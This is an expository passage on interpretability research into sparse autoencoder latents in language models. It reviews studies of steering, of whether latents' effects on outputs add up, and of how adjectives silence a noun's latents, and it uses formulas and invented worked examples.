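Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored the inputs and outputs of 100 random latents in each layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction points towards most, much as in VocabProj. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score is high if amplifying the latent makes a token from the list much more likely after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

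Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. One on layer 8 activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. When Arad and colleagues turned it up, the model didn't write about primary things, and at a high setting it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent on layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

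Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. This may help explain why adding an adjective turns off more of a noun's latents in deep layers, since latents about upcoming words are likely to change with the adjective. Labels written from activating examples are also most likely to mislead in these deep layers.

Choosing latents by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over the SAE results published in an earlier benchmark. The gain over their own unfiltered latents was smaller, with the steering score rising from 0.293 to 0.546 on one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 on another. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports further gains from choosing latents by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities.

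### Adding up single effects

Suppose we know what the "yellow" latent and the "shovel" latent each do to the output. It would be convenient if their joint effect were the sum of the two. An SAE's decoder does add the two directions together, but the layers after it are not linear, so the effects on the output may not add up. (PolySAE puts interactions into the decoder, whereas these arise in the model itself.)

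Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far single effects add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token and removed random subsets of them. If $h$ is the original activation and $S$ is the set of latents they kept, the altered activation is:

$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i$$

The sum is over the removed latents, where $z_i$ is each latent's strength and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The rest of the activation stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then ran the rest of the model and recorded one number, $g(S)$, such as how strongly the model's output favored the correct verb form.

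Next, they looked for the best prediction of $g(S)$ that gives each latent a fixed effect:

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in behaviour that this prediction leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_S\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_S\, g(S)}$$

$\text{SAR}_2$ is the same measure when the prediction also has a term for every pair of latents.

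In an invented example, two latents are labelled "shovel" and "garden". The behaviour is how much more likely the model is to output "dig" than "paint" as the next word.

| | Neither | "Shovel" only | "Garden" only | Both | $\text{SAR}_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add up | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0% |
| The latents reinforce each other | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3.8% |
| Either latent is enough | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33% |

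In the second row, the best fit starts at −0.5 and adds 3 for "shovel" and 4 for "garden". It predicts −0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 6.5, so every prediction is off by 0.5. The average squared error is 0.25 and the variance is 6.5, so the fit leaves 0.25/6.5, or 3.8%, of the variance unexplained.

The residual can be small even when effects measured one at a time predict the combinations poorly. Measuring each latent alone would give effects of 2 and 3, which predict 5 for the pair, but the true value is 7. The best fit is closer because it also uses the result for both latents together. A low $\text{SAR}_1$ therefore means only that some set of fixed effects predicts the combinations well.

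In the third row, removing either latent alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

### How much the single effects explain

Sixteen latents have 65,536 possible subsets. Ma, Mei and Sala sampled 384 of these per prompt, fitted the effects on 256 and tested them on the other 128. They did this in 18 settings, combining three models (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) with six behaviours, which included repeating a name, recalling a fact and choosing between "he" and "she". Each setting used one fairly late layer.

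The unexplained share was often small, with a median across prompts of 1.5% to 8.2%, depending on the setting. In all three models, the share was larger for recalling facts than for repeating names or making verbs agree.

To test whether the SAE's particular directions mattered, they replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures spanned the same space and added up to the same total, so only the way the total was divided changed. The SAE's latents had a lower unexplained share than the mixtures in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 2.2% for the latents and 12.0% for the mixtures. The gap was much smaller in some other settings, such as comparing numbers in Mistral, where the medians were 6.5% and 6.6%.

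This is good evidence that SAE latents divide up an activation better than an arbitrary division does. But part of the gap could arise because a single latent produces nearly all the variation. In that case, fixed effects would fit well however nonlinear the model is, because that latent has only two states. Random mixtures would spread its contribution over many units, and interactions would then appear between them. Showing how much of the variation comes from each latent would help settle this.

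Ma, Mei and Sala ranked the held-out subsets by predicted behaviour and compared this with the true ranking. Adding pair terms to the single effects raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996, and the correlation improved in all 18 settings. The same number of randomly chosen three-way terms did worse, so the gain wasn't just due to having more terms.

Despite the correlation of 0.978, predictions from single effects were wrong about whether removing a subset of latents would raise or lower the behaviour in 5% to 13% of cases, depending on the setting. Including pairs reduced this to between 2% and 11%.

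The results also depend on the layer and the number of latents. In Mistral, the unexplained share for repeating a name was 17.7% at layer 8 and 2.0% at layer 24. Shares fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons, but for the same task in Llama the share rose from 20.0% to 25.6%. Random mixtures showed much the same trend, so part of the decline is probably because less computation remains after later layers. In Gemma 3 1B, the share for comparing numbers rose from 4.6% with six latents to 8.7% with 20. A full signature has far more than 20 latents, so it may contain more interactions than these figures suggest.

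### When the latents come from different layers

Single effects were much worse predictors in a steering experiment. Ma, Mei and Sala took 16 latents from Llama 3.1 8B, each from a different layer, that an earlier study had found useful for answering exam questions. They added random combinations of the latents' directions to the model and measured its accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. They fitted the effects on half of 1,024 combinations and tested them on the rest.

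| Prediction | Unexplained share | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 64% | 0.587 |
| Single effects and pairs | 39% | 0.779 |

A researcher who chose a combination of directions by adding up their individual effects would often choose badly. One reason may be that a direction added at layer 12 changes the activations that later layers receive, including the layers where the other directions are added.

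However, some of the unexplained share is probably due to the limited number of combinations used for fitting. The unexplained share was 78% in a smaller version with 256 combinations, compared with 64% with 512. Accuracy can also change abruptly, because a question counts as right or wrong even when the model is almost undecided. If a small change tips the answer, the jump in accuracy looks like an interaction.

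The pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry, but lowered it from 0.506 to 0.416 in law and slightly in economics, engineering and mathematics. Each subject had only 100 questions, so these figures are less certain than the overall ones.

### Fixed prompts and changing prompts

These results seem at first to conflict with those of Bolik and colleagues, who found that adding adjectives typically silences 20% to 60% of a noun's latents. If the effects of latents nearly add up, it seems odd that one ordinary word can change so many of the active latents. The pattern across layers also seems inconsistent, because adjectives silence the most latents in deep layers, where single effects usually add up best.

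The two studies vary different things. Ma, Mei and Sala keep the prompt fixed and switch its active latents on and off. Bolik and colleagues change the prompt and record which latents are active. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, as in this invented example, where the numbers are each latent's effect on the preference for "dig":

| Latent | Effect on "shovel" | Effect on "yellow shovel" |
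|---|---|---|
| shovel | 3 | inactive |
| tools | 1 | 1 |
| toys | inactive | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

Within each phrase, the effects add up exactly, so $\text{SAR}_1$ is zero and adding up the active latents on each phrase correctly predicts the model's preference. But half of the latents on "shovel" are lost when "yellow" is added, so someone who monitors only the "shovel" latent will wrongly conclude that the shovel is no longer there.

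The additivity study can't detect this failure, because it starts from the latents that are already active. It also fits a new set of effects for each prompt, so the "shovel" latent could add 3 in one sentence and 0.5 in another, and both sentences could still have an unexplained share of zero. The study doesn't compare the effects with the latents' labels either. A latent labelled "competitive bidding" could promote "war" by a fixed amount and still be perfectly additive.

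The adjective study, by contrast, shows that latents stop firing but not whether their absence changes the output, because Bolik and colleagues didn't remove latents or measure their effects. The lost latents might have had little influence, or new latents might have taken over their effects, as the "toys" latent partly does here.

Mei and Ma trained safety classifiers on latents and measured both the change in each latent and its effect on the classifier's decision. The roughly 20 latents with the largest consistent shifts accounted for 43% of the total absolute contribution to changes in the classifier's score in Gemma and 56% in Llama. On average, each contributed 11 to 17 times as much as a latent with a similar classifier weight. So at least some of the latents that shift when a prompt changes affect a computation that uses them. But a linear classifier adds up its inputs by design,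 so it can't show whether the language model's own layers do the same.

A direct test would combine the two designs. A researcher could take "The shovel stood by the gate" and "The yellow shovel stood by the gate", and choose a behaviour that the label implies, such as a preference for "dig". They would then remove random subsets of latents at the noun in both sentences, drawn from all the latents that are among the strongest in either one. Finally, they would fit the effects on the plain sentence and check whether these predict the results for the modified one.

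If they fail while newly fitted effects succeed, the effects are still additive but have changed with the adjective. If the newly fitted effects fail too, the latents interact. Either way, comparing the "shovel" latent's own effect in the two sentences would show whether the label's description of output still holds for the modified phrase.
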